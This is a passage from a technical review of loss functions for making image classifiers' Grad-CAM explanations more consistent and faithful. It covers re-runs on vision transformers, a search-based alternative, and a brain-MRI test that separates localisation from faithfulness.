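| Ordinary | 46.1 | 0.584 | 77.5 | 0.819 |
| CGC | 47.8 | 0.298 | 76.1 | 0.632 |
| DRE | 53.0 | 0.644 | 79.5 | 0.840 |

DRE raised accuracy by 6.9 points on Terra Incognita and 2.0 on VLCS, but the gains were uneven. On Terra Incognita, the gain was 14.3 points at one camera location and 0.2 at another. On VLCS, it was 5.6 points on the VOC2007 photographs and between 0.4 and 1.2 on the other three collections. The accuracy figures for ordinary training come from an earlier benchmark paper, so differences in training set-up could account for part of the gain, as they apparently did for Guo and colleagues' method on pedestrian images.

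An ablation on VOC2007 separates the two terms.

| Training | Accuracy | Insertion AUC | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Consistency term only | 78.1 | 0.756 | 0.909 |
| Penalty on total heat only | 71.2 | 0.698 | 0.364 |
| Both | 80.2 | 0.772 | 0.773 |

The consistency term raised accuracy by 3.5 points but left Insertion AUC practically unchanged, so more faithful heatmaps probably do not explain the gain. Passing blended photographs through the network may alone have helped. The closest comparison is ordinary mixup, which trains on blends of random pairs of images and their labels. It scored 47.9% on Terra Incognita and 77.4% on VLCS, well below DRE. A stricter control would train on DRE's own blends, which combine images of the same class from two sources, with a loss on the label only.

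The penalty on total heat lowered the consistency loss far more than the consistency term did, presumably because fainter heatmaps differ by smaller amounts.

In the first test of CGC by another group, Tang Li and colleagues found lower insertion scores than with ordinary training on all eight held-out sources. On Terra Incognita, the average was about half as high. These results contradict the original paper's only evidence on faithfulness, a slight increase in insertion score that Pillai and colleagues reported on ImageNet, although the tests differed. Tang Li and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and tested them on unfamiliar sources. They also used batches of 16 images, which would leave CGC with 15 negatives per image instead of 255. An unsuitable lambda could also have lowered the scores.

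### R2ET: keeping the most important pixels the same

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents R2ET, a method for protecting explanations from adversarial changes to the input, which are too small to notice and alter the explanation but not the prediction. R2ET explains a prediction by the gradient with respect to each input value instead of Grad-CAM. It aims to keep the list of the $k$ most important pixels stable, because two explanations can be numerically close and still have different pixels at the top. This does not ensure that the listed pixels are the right ones. One training term widens the gap in importance between the top $k$ pixels and the rest, and another makes the gradients change more slowly as the input changes. Training takes two extra backward passes per step, whereas searching for the worst perturbation can take 40. On CIFAR-10,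 66.5% of an ordinary network's top 50 pixels were still in the top 50 after an attack, compared with 75.0% for R2ET. The smoothness term alone reached 77.1%, so the ranking term did not help there. The ranking term did help on a dataset of brain networks, where ordinary training scored 45.5%, smoothness alone 58.2% and both terms together 71.6%.

### Better heatmaps without a heatmap loss

All the methods so far add an explanation term to the loss. *How to Probe* suggests that the choice of ordinary classification loss may itself make a large difference to the explanations. Gairola and colleagues froze networks that had been pretrained in various ways, with and without labels, and trained only a new classification layer on top of each, once with cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. Each network's features were the same in both runs, so any difference in the explanations had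 to come from the new layer.

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, and neither does adding the same vector $\Delta w$ to every class's output weights. But this does change the class activation map:

$$\sum_k (w^c_k+\Delta w_k)A^k_{ij}=M^c_{ij}+\sum_k\Delta w_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Every class receives the same additional map. The toy network from the beginning shows the effect. Its output weights are 2 and −1, and its rival class has weights of zero and hence a logit of 0. Adding 3 to the second weight of both classes raises the logits from 1.5 and 0 to 3 and 1.5. The correct class still has a probability of 0.82, but its map changes:

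$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the ReLU, a third of the heat is now at the bottom right, where there was none before. Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent classification layers for a real network. They tested both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the layers. LRP assigned 65.7% of the positive attribution to the correct cell of a composite image with one layer, and 11.9% with the other.

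Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{BCE}=-\sum_c\big[t_c\log\sigma(y^c)+(1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(y^c))\big],$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Raising the logits of wrong classes now costs something. In the toy example, cross-entropy stays at 0.20 after the shift while binary cross-entropy rises from 0.89 to 1.75. The layer therefore has a reason to rely on features specific to each class.

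On composites, with a ResNet-50 and LRP, the share of attribution in the correct cell rose from 52% to 92% for features from DINO, a method of training without labels. It rose from 50% to 80% and from 48% to 66% for two other such methods, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. In the experiments on vision transformers, accuracy on standard models changed by only −1.2 to +0.4 points. Replacing the single layer with a small network of two or three specially designed layers improved both measures. With DINO features and Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and the share in the correct cell from 70% to 89%. GC and CGC, by contrast, had lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

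Other changes to training can also improve heatmap scores. *LICO* (2023) aligns a network's image features with text and reports better Pointing Game scores on MS-COCO for every heatmap method it tested. In the GC paper, max pooling alone raised ResNet-18's Content Heatmap score by more than GC did.

However, the results in *How to Probe* do not carry over easily to GC and CGC. Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, whose layers are modified to make the networks easier to interpret, and not on conventional networks like those Pillai's group used. The gains were also much smaller on whole photographs with annotated boxes. For vision transformers, the share of attribution inside the box (the same measure as Content Heatmap) rose by at most 1.1 points over all object sizes and sometimes fell slightly, whereas CGC raised Content Heatmap by 17 points on a ResNet-50. Switching to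 binary cross-entropy might therefore reproduce some of GC's improvement on composites, but nothing so far suggests it would reproduce CGC's.

Neither the GC nor the CGC paper controls for the classification layer. On ImageNet, both compare networks trained with cross-entropy, so the choice of classification loss does not favour either side. But the last layer trains along with the rest of the network, and the heatmap loss can push its weights in directions that do not affect cross-entropy. For example, training with GC could lower the penalty by adding the same vector to every class's output weights, if that vector removes heat from the distractors. The heatmaps would improve without changing any prediction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions did change, but it could account for part of the gain.

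Testing this on the ResNets would take little compute. One could subtract the average of all the classes' output weights from each class's weights, in both the ordinary and the specially trained network, and recompute the heatmaps. The subtraction leaves every predicted probability the same and removes any vector the classes' weights share, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the features or from real differences between the classes' weights. For CGC, the test would require no training, since Pillai and colleagues have published their ResNet-50.

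## 2026: the losses re-run on vision transformers

Pillai's group developed GC and CGC on convolutional networks, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers (ViTs). In 2026, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned two ViTs with both losses and compared the results with those of their own new method. They first had to define a Grad-CAM heatmap for a transformer.

### Grad-CAM on a transformer

Like ALBEF's image encoder, a ViT represents each patch of the image by a vector, or token. ViT-B/16, the "base" size, has 12 layers and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14 patches. The ViT also has a class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, attention passes information between tokens, and after the last layer the network computes the class scores from the class token alone.

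This last step breaks the usual recipe. Let $x_i$ be the final vector of patch $i$. The class score $y^c$ does not depend on it, so

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}=0$$

for every patch. If the channel weights are averages of these gradients, they are all zero and the heatmap is blank. In a ResNet with average pooling, by contrast, every cell of the last layer has the gradient $w^c_k/Z$.

Researchers therefore have to take the heatmap from somewhere else. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six possible places in each layer, including the patch vectors before attention and the attention weights themselves. The channel weights can come from the patches' gradients or from the class token's. These choices give well over 100 plausible heatmaps for a single ViT-B/16. For a photograph of a terrier, some heatmaps highlighted the dog, others highlighted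 its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

Few publications explain which version they use. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited a paper that did. The sample covers only three publication archives, but the problem is evidently common. It matters more when Grad-CAM is used for training than for illustration, because two teams could train a ViT for "Grad-CAM consistency" and reward different behaviour.

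Rankings of attribution (heatmap) methods on convolutional networks such as ResNets also do not reliably carry over to transformers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does Explainability Transfer?* by comparing 13 methods on eight networks.

### Grad-ECLIP in place of Grad-CAM

Jiao and colleagues trained GC and CGC with Grad-ECLIP, a heatmap method that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Grad-ECLIP* to explain how CLIP matches images with text. It uses the last attention layer, where each patch supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network compares the keys with the class token's query $q$ to decide how much of each value to add to the class token. If $o$ is the resulting sum, the heat at patch $i$ is

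$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(s_i\sum_k w_k v_{ik}\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial o_k}.$$

The values replace the feature maps, and $w_k$ replaces Grad-CAM's channel weights. These gradients do not vanish, because $o$ feeds into the class token. The factor $s_i$ is the similarity of $q$ and $k_i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues use it instead of the actual attention weights, because those are concentrated on so few patches that the heatmap would miss important regions.

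For example, let $w=(1,-1)$. A patch with the value $(3,1)$ and a similarity of 0.5 gets a heat of 1. A patch with the value $(1,2)$ gets a heat of 0 because its weighted sum is negative.

On CLIP, Grad-ECLIP did clearly better than Grad-CAM, with an Insertion AUC of 0.384 against 0.268 and a Deletion AUC of 0.246 against 0.342. For an ordinary ViT classifier, the kind Jiao and colleagues trained, Zhao and colleagues show only example pictures. Replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP is reasonable, but it means the re-runs test modified versions of GC and CGC.

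### Accuracy and robustness

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for two passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the two rows of error scores, where lower is better. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of test photographs, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings. The "hard photographs" are natural images selected because they fool classifiers.

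| Test | Pretrained | Plain fine-tuning | GC | CGC | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.44 | 82.15 | 82.51 | 82.50 | 82.58 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 77.37 | 78.20 | 78.58 | 78.69 | 78.86 |
| Corrupted images (error) | 40.86 | 42.03 | 39.78 | 38.98 | 38.75 |
| Perturbed images (error) | 19.51 | 19.40 | 18.03 | 17.38 | 17.36 |
| ObjectNet | 36.13 | 36.55 | 38.78 | 39.12 | 40.87 |
| Sketches | 35.43 | 29.29 | 36.70 | 35.75 | 36.74 |
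| Artistic renditions | 33.73 | 32.70 | 35.72 | 34.73 | 36.29 |
| Hard photographs | 16.00 | 19.59 | 18.13 | 19.65 | 21.09 |

On ImageNet, GC and CGC both beat plain fine-tuning by about 0.35 points, or roughly 180 of the 50,000 validation images. The new method's lead over GC is only 35 images, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The differences are larger on unusual images. On sketches, for example, plain fine-tuning lowered the pretrained network's accuracy by six points, while GC and CGC raised it slightly.

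These are the most favourable accuracy results for the two losses on ImageNet. In the original experiments, both lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 1.5 points. Two possible reasons for the difference are that the ViT started from pretrained weights and that it keeps no running averages for additional images to disturb.

The results on ImageNet-100 don't fit either explanation well. GC lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 1.66 points and CGC lowered it by 1.00. For the larger ViT-L/16, the drops were 2.40 and 2.10 points. Pillai and colleagues had also found a larger drop on their 100-class subset than on the full dataset, so the pattern may not be due to chance.

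### Searching for the regions that sustain a prediction

Instead of using gradient heatmaps, Jiao and colleagues' own method finds the evidence for a prediction by showing the network parts of the image. It uses LIMA, a search procedure from Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*. Ruoyu Chen is a lead author of both papers. For each training image, the method does the following:

1. It divides the image into 16 regions, blacks them all out and reveals them one at a time. At each step it tries several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.
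2. It stops when the revealed regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The ordered list of revealed regions becomes the target.
3. It discards the target if the network misclassified the image, was not confident enough, or needed too large an area. The image then contributes only to the classification loss.
4. It transforms the image and moves the listed regions with it. After a left-to-right flip, a region at the top left becomes one at the top right.
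5. It trains the network so that the same search on the transformed image would select the moved regions in the same order and stop at the same point.

The score in the first step has three parts. The consistency score is the network's output for the predicted class when given only the revealed regions. The collaboration score is 1 minus its output for that class when given only the rest of the image. The confidence score measures how decisive the prediction is.

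Two losses carry out the last step. Write $q_i(r)$ for the score after adding region $r$ at step $i$, $r_i^*$ for the target region, $C_i$ for the other remaining candidates and $\delta$ for a margin. The ranking loss is

$$L_{rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{r\in C_i}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big)}{\sum_i|C_i|}.$$

It is zero if the target region beats every rival by the margin at every step. The truncation loss applies when all the target regions are visible:

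$$L_{trunc}=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-p+\delta),$$

where $p$ is the consistency score at that point.

Suppose an image has four regions, and the search chose the top left and then the top right to recognise a puma. After a flip, the target is the top right and then the top left. At the first step, the top right scores 0.5, the top left 0.6 and the other two 0.1 each. With a margin of 0.1, the top left violates the margin by 0.2. At the second step, the top left beats both remaining regions by more than the margin. The total violation of 0.2 over five comparisons gives a ranking loss of 0.04. If the two regions together give "puma" a consistency score of 0.6, the truncation loss is 0.2 and the two losses sum to 0.24.

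The search isn't differentiable, but the losses don't need gradients through it, because the target list is fixed within a training step and the scores are ordinary network outputs for partly blacked-out images. Each step therefore needs only one backward pass and avoids the second derivatives that CGC requires.

Like the earlier losses, the method can reinforce the wrong evidence. For example, a correctly classified image of a fish passes the filter even if the network recognised the fish by the hand holding it.

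### What the training costs

The table gives the costs for one pass through ImageNet with ViT-B on one Nvidia A100 graphics card.

| Training | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 33.7 |
| CGC | 5.4 | 64.2 |
| Search-based method | 5.4 | 38.9 |

The saving in memory is substantial, because CGC needs almost twice as much memory as ordinary training. The equal training times are less informative, because Jiao and colleagues apply their losses only at every twentieth step. If the 5.4 hours include this shortcut, as they appear to, the method adds 2.8 hours for 5% of the steps and would add about 56 hours if it ran at every step. If the measured version of CGC ran at every step, CGC would add less than ten minutes when applied at every twentieth. Nobody has reported how well CGC would work on that schedule.

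### Scores from the same search

The main results on explanation quality come from ImageNet-100. Higher is better, except for Deletion.

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Stability | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Baseline | 93.60 | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B | GC | 91.94 | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| ViT-B | CGC | 92.60 | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B | Search-based | 93.32 | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
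| ViT-L | Baseline | 92.18 | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L | GC | 89.78 | 0.15 | 0.391 | 0.086 |
| ViT-L | CGC | 90.08 | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 |
| ViT-L | Search-based | 91.91 | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

GC and CGC train for stability, but the stability score did not improve. The last three columns, which include stability, don't use Grad-ECLIP heatmaps. To measure stability, Jiao and colleagues run LIMA on an image and on its flipped copy, and compute how far the two sets of regions overlap. This score therefore can't show whether the heatmaps that CGC trained follow a flip better than before.

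The stability score also depends on the size of the regions. It is the area the two regions have in common divided by their combined area, but if the combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, Jiao and colleagues multiply the result by the fraction of the image left uncovered. Suppose both regions cover a fraction $p$ of the image in unrelated places. They have $p^2$ in common and together cover $2p-p^2$. For the baseline's average of 55%, the score is 0.38 before the penalty and 0.08 after it. For 31%, the average after search-based training, the score is 0.18 and there is no penalty. Smaller regions could therefore more than double the score without following the flip any better.

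Size is probably not the whole explanation, because the locations of real regions are related. One ablation variant, trained with the confidence score alone, reached a stability of 0.25 with regions as large as the baseline's.

The actual size of the regions is uncertain. For the same ViT-B, three of the paper's tables give average areas of 31.04%, 37.03% and 24.48%. The 37.03% figure is also given for ViT-L, so it may be a copying error. The table with the 31.04% figure has ImageNet-1K in its caption, but several of its other values are identical to those reported elsewhere for ImageNet-100.

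A more basic problem with Insertion and Deletion is that the new method trains the network to do well on the scores these tests add up, which are LIMA's consistency and collaboration scores. LIMA also chooses the order in which regions appear. Unlike the fine-tuning with GC and CGC, the new method also trains the network on partly black images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of a typical Insertion score comes from images very unlike normal photographs, so familiarity with such images could be a considerable advantage.

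Both measures improved on both networks, and the gains are too large to dismiss. One would expect such gains if the predictions had come to depend on fewer regions. However, the evidence comes from tests on blacked-out images, and the method had trained the networks directly for those.

The scores for GC and CGC are inconsistent. GC lowered both Insertion and Deletion, which may only mean that networks trained with it are less confident about incomplete pictures. CGC more than doubled ViT-B's Deletion score, making it worse, but slightly improved ViT-L's.

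In the ablation on lambda, stability was 0.14 at a lambda of zero, 0.29 at 0.01, 0.27 at both 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.34 at 1. Most of the change thus came with the smallest nonzero weight. The row for zero is identical to the baseline, so it may describe a network that did not go through the same fine-tuning. If so, the fine-tuning itself could account for part of the improvement. The same question arises with the CGC paper.

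### Localisation with Grad-ECLIP

Jiao and colleagues also used Grad-ECLIP to score localisation. These scores are their only results based on the heatmaps that their versions of GC and CGC trained. The second measure, which they call the Energy Pointing Game, is the same as Content Heatmap (CH). All figures are percentages.

| Training | ViT-B, PG | ViT-B, CH | ViT-L, PG | ViT-L, CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
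| Baseline | 86.64 | 74.00 | 49.06 | 44.79 |
| GC | 88.40 | 71.33 | 49.82 | 47.01 |
| CGC | 85.44 | 64.01 | 56.30 | 50.60 |
| Search-based | 86.38 | 74.97 | 55.94 | 50.53 |

No method did best throughout. CGC had raised Content Heatmap by 17 points on a ResNet-50, but here it lowered the score by 10 points on ViT-B and raised it by 6 on ViT-L. The gain on ViT-L is hard to interpret because Grad-ECLIP may not suit that network. The baseline classified over 92% of the ImageNet-100 images correctly, yet the hottest point of its heatmap was on the object less than half the time.

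With LIMA regions instead of heatmaps, the search-based method came first on both networks. The Pointing Game is much easier in this version because any overlap between the selected regions and the annotated box counts as a hit. The highest score in the ablations, 92.2%, came from a variant whose regions covered 81% of the image. The full method's improvement on ViT-B, from 82.4% to 89.1%, is more convincing because its regions shrank.

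### Re-implementation by competitors

Jiao and colleagues compared GC and CGC with their own method, but may not have used the best settings for them. They trained both at a learning rate of 0.0002, four times the rate for their own method. A higher rate changes a pretrained network more, which could explain some of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-100. They set lambda to 0.5 for GC and 0.1 for CGC and report no tests of other values.

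GC needs another adaptation that the paper does not describe. A standard ViT-B/16 has learned position information for only 14 by 14 patches, too few for a full-size composite, so one has to shrink the composite or stretch the position information to fit.

The results for DRE show how much such choices can matter. DRE raised accuracy in Tang Li and colleagues' own experiments, but in Jiao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning with it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.44% to 78.77%. Both results may be correct, since the datasets and networks differ, but a weak result from a competitor's version of a method is not strong evidence against it.

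The manuscript also looks unfinished. It still contains a note to verify the name of a metric, and it refers to a table for ViT-B's accuracy on shifted, rotated, warped and rescaled images, but the table doesn't contain those results. It does give them for two convolutional networks. The search-based method raised average accuracy on transformed images by 0.55 points on a ResNet-50 and 0.33 points on a ConvNeXt-B, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.12 and 0.30 points, respectively. That comparison omits GC and CGC, although they are easiest to run on a ResNet-50.

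### What a fairer test would add

The most important addition is the direct measure of consistency that Akter and colleagues recommend. The cosine similarity between the aligned Grad-ECLIP heatmaps of an image and its flipped copy would be enough, and it requires no search.

Insertion and Deletion tests can use the same heatmaps. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports an Insertion AUC of 0.498 and a Deletion AUC of 0.286 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ViT-B/16, at 0.014 seconds per heatmap. The test should fill the removed areas in several ways, because Picard and colleagues found that the fill strongly affects which attribution methods score best on Deletion, on both a ViT and a ResNet-50. A run in random order would be a useful control here too, as would a network fine-tuned on randomly blacked-out images without any target.

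Every method should also get equal tuning of the learning rate and lambda, and several runs. The comparison should include a ResNet-50 because Grad-CAM has a clear meaning for that architecture.

Finally, a retrained transformer should compete with an untouched one that has a steadier heatmap method. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, show that the heatmaps of two other methods change noticeably when the image turns by five degrees and shifts by a few pixels. They attribute much of this instability to the way a ViT handles patches and attention. Their method computes attributions for 50 slightly rotated and perturbed copies, turns them back and averages them:

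$$\bar g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_j^{-1}\big(g(T_j(x))\big).$$

Here $g$ is a modified gradient that leaves out some of the unstable terms. The network's weights stay the same, so accuracy can't fall. On composites, the method scored 65.8% with one transformer, against 53.8% for the best alternative. But if the network uses different evidence after a small rotation, the averaged heatmap can hide the change from anyone checking the model, while retraining is at least meant to remove it.

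## 2026: a brain-scan test that separates location from faithfulness

In October 2026, Akter and colleagues tested CGC on a ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM has a clear meaning, using brain scans instead of photographs. They scored the same heatmaps separately for location and faithfulness.

### CGC on 3,064 brain scans

The dataset contains 3,064 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) slices from 233 patients, and radiologists outlined the tumour in each slice. The network has to distinguish meningiomas, gliomas and pituitary tumours. Akter and colleagues trained one network with cross-entropy alone and another with CGC added. They repeated this five times, holding out about a fifth of the patients for testing each time. All runs used a lambda of 0.25, the same random seed and batches of 16 images, which gave each image 15 negatives.

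All slices from one patient stayed in the same group, so no network was trained on slices from a test patient. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four kinds of network on the same slices and found that scores rose by 3 to 5 points when slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

The table gives means and standard deviations over the five test groups. Higher is better, except for Deletion.

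| Measure | Cross-entropy | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 ± 1.91 | 94.87 ± 1.56 |
| Pointing Game (%) | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 |
| Content Heatmap (%) | 11.17 ± 1.60 | 18.01 ± 2.70 |
| Insertion AUC | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion AUC | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation gains are more than twice the spread between groups, although 82% of the heat still lies outside the tumour with CGC. The changes in Insertion, Deletion and accuracy are smaller than the spread, and Akter and colleagues do not count the accuracy gain as an improvement. The spreads reflect only differences between patients. The experiment used a single seed, so it is unknown how much the results would change with a second training run.

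Insertion improved and Deletion got worse, as they would if CGC had merely made the network more confident about incomplete scans.

Akter and colleagues did not measure transformation consistency, the property that CGC directly trains for, although in a few example scans the CGC heatmaps seem to follow a flip better than the baseline's.

### Removing regions instead of pixels

The last row of the table needs an explanation. Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), which Rieger and Hansen introduced in *IROF* (2020), is a deletion test that removes whole regions. Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so removing one of them destroys little information. IROF therefore divides the image into regions of similar pixels (70 in this experiment), ranks them by average heat, and replaces them one at a time, hottest first, with a plain colour. If $p_k$ is the probability of the class after $k$ of the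 $K$ regions have gone, the score is

$$\mathrm{IROF}=1-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2\,p_0}.$$

The sum is the area under the deletion curve divided by the starting probability. In the earlier deletion example, the good ranking had an area of 0.275 and the poor one 0.625, both from a starting probability of 0.9. If the four steps had removed regions, the IROF scores, which are one minus this sum, would be 0.69 and 0.31.

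*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains why Deletion and IROF can disagree. A heatmap that highlights the few pixels that disturb the network most may score well on Deletion but not on IROF, while one that highlights the right regions may do the opposite. IROF seems the fairer test for Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid can't single out pixels.

The overall score did not change, but IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53 for meningiomas and fell from 0.42 to 0.39 for gliomas. Both changes are smaller than the spread between test groups, which was about 0.15 for each tumor type with CGC.

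### The pituitary tumours

Pituitary tumours gave the strangest results. Both networks classified over 94% of them correctly, but the hottest point of the heatmap lay on the tumour in only 7.13% of slices with ordinary training and 12.67% with CGC. Only 3.21% and 5.11% of the heat, respectively, fell inside the tumour's outline. Yet these heatmaps had by far the best IROF scores, 0.91 and 0.92.

The coarse grid may cause some of the misses. A ResNet-50 reduces these 384-pixel scans to 12 by 12 cells, so a peak in the cell next to a small tumour counts as a miss. But misses would also occur if the network recognised pituitary tumours by something else in the scan and the heatmap correctly showed this.

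The dataset makes that quite plausible. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, achieved high accuracy on it without giving the classifier any information about the tumour. They attribute this to the way radiologists chose slices from each MRI scan. The pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, so slices chosen to show a pituitary tumour tend to pass through that level, and the surrounding anatomy can reveal the tumour type.

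Li and Oluwadare found the same weakness in 44 of their trained networks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three types, which would be 0.33 for guessing. The networks scored between 0.80 and 0.93 with only the pixels outside the tumour visible, but between 0.36 and 0.48 with only the tumour visible.

The low scores do not prove that the networks ignored the tumours. Li and Oluwadare point out that the networks had trained on complete scans, so a tumour on an otherwise empty image was very unfamiliar to them. The high scores are stronger evidence, although a blanked-out tumour leaves a hole whose position and outline may be clues.

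This flaw makes it risky to treat a higher localisation score as progress. If a network identifies the tumour type from the level of the slice, a faithful heatmap should highlight the anatomy that shows the level. Moving the heat to the tumour would make the heatmap less faithful, unless the network also started to use the tumour.

### What an erased scan looks like to the network

The heatmaps could also have little to do with the high IROF score for pituitary tumours. Deletion tests end with an image that consists only of the fill, and Picard and colleagues found that, with most of the usual fills, networks still confidently predict some class for such images. A three-class network has to divide all its probability among those classes, so if it predicts "meningioma" for the fill-only image, the probability of "pituitary tumour" will collapse during deletion regardless of the order in which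 regions are removed.

The baseline's scores for each type fit this explanation:

| Tumour type | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | IROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Glioma | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Pituitary | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Meningiomas have the best Insertion score and the worst Deletion score, and the reverse is true for pituitary tumours. Better heatmaps should improve all three scores together, so much of the difference between the types probably comes from how the network classifies nearly empty scans. Akter and colleagues could check this by showing the network a blank image.

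The fill also affects which heatmap methods score best on Deletion. Picard and colleagues show that this happens even with a linear model, whose output is

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b.$$

Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $|w_i x_i|$, so the pixel's importance depends on both its weight and its brightness. Adding noise to the pixel changes the output in proportion to $w_i$ alone. For example, a dark pixel might have a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3, and a bright one a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the bright pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes it by 1.5 and 0.5, so the dark pixel matters more. Both rankings are valid because the first test measures the effect of removing a pixel's current value, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that value.

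A better fill would remove information and still leave an image that resembles the network's usual inputs. None of the standard fills that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The problem is worse for Insertion, which starts from the strangest image. That may be why its rankings look stable, because the heatmap that makes the image recognisable fastest will rank first with almost any fill. Jiao and colleagues' search-based attributions don't avoid the problem, since the search also blacks out parts of the image.

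Repeating the CGC test with several fills would show whether the 0.05 changes in Insertion and Deletion even keep their direction.

### How the three properties come apart

Akter and colleagues argue that researchers should measure consistency, localisation and faithfulness separately, because success on one does not imply success on another. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, given the spreads and the doubtful tests. The argument does not depend on the experiment, though, because a constructed example of success on one property and failure on another is enough to show that the first does not imply the second.

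The heatmap on the hand holding the fish was consistent and faithful but missed the object. The same could happen with brain scans if one hospital supplied most of the glioma scans and its scanner left a bright streak near the edge of every image. The heat would move with the streak when a scan was flipped, but the Pointing Game and Content Heatmap scores would both be zero.

Such artefacts are a realistic concern. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala and colleagues (2026) examined a different public collection of brain scans, used to train models to distinguish scans with tumours from those without. A model given only the file size, image dimensions and compression settings scored 0.959, compared with 0.967 for a ResNet-50 given the images. The ResNet-50 had no direct access to the file properties, but the pixels retain traces of how each scan was acquired and saved.

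A heatmap can also lie exactly on the tumour without showing what the decision depends on. Let the tumour be in the top left cell of the last layer, and let the class activation map be

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives a logit of 2. Cells in the last layer can hold information from outside their own patches, so suppose the value of 8 depends on the eye sockets at the bottom right, which reveal the level of the slice. Content Heatmap is 100%. Covering the tumour leaves the logit at 2, while covering the eye sockets reduces it to 0. Grad-CAM has correctly identified the cell that holds the evidence, but not the pixels the evidence came from.

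Faithful heatmaps can also be inconsistent. A network might recognise a glioma by its bright rim in the original scan and by the shape of the surrounding tissue in the mirrored one. Faithful heatmaps would mark the rim in one scan and the tissue in the other, so they would not match after alignment. This mismatch would be useful because it would show that the network gives the same answer for different reasons. A consistency loss helps if it makes the network use the same evidence in both scans, but it hides the problem if it only makes the heatmaps look alike.

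Agreement between training runs doesn't prove an explanation correct either. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Ten runs of the same architecture typically produced similar heatmaps, but different architectures agreed only weakly, even when they predicted the ratings about equally well. Each architecture may have used different cues, in which case a stable heatmap could be right about its own network and still be weak evidence of what people notice in the pictures.

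### What a defence of CGC would need

Pillai and colleagues have a reasonable answer to these objections. They assume that Grad-CAM is faithful, citing the sanity check, and try to change the model. If the assumption holds, heat that moves from the background to the object means that the network has started to use the object. They therefore conclude from the volleyball example that CGC reduced a spurious correlation with the player's arms.

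The defence is partly right, because moving the Grad-CAM heat in a ResNet's last layer changes the computation. The brain-scan results do not refute it, because mixed scores from imperfect tests do not show that the network relies on the same evidence as before.

But the assumption also has to hold after training, and the sanity check does not guarantee that it will. Training can alter a network's heatmaps while barely changing its predictions, so accuracy does not show whether the explanations are right. On ImageNet, leaving the negatives out of CGC changed ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points but lowered its Content Heatmap score by 32 points.

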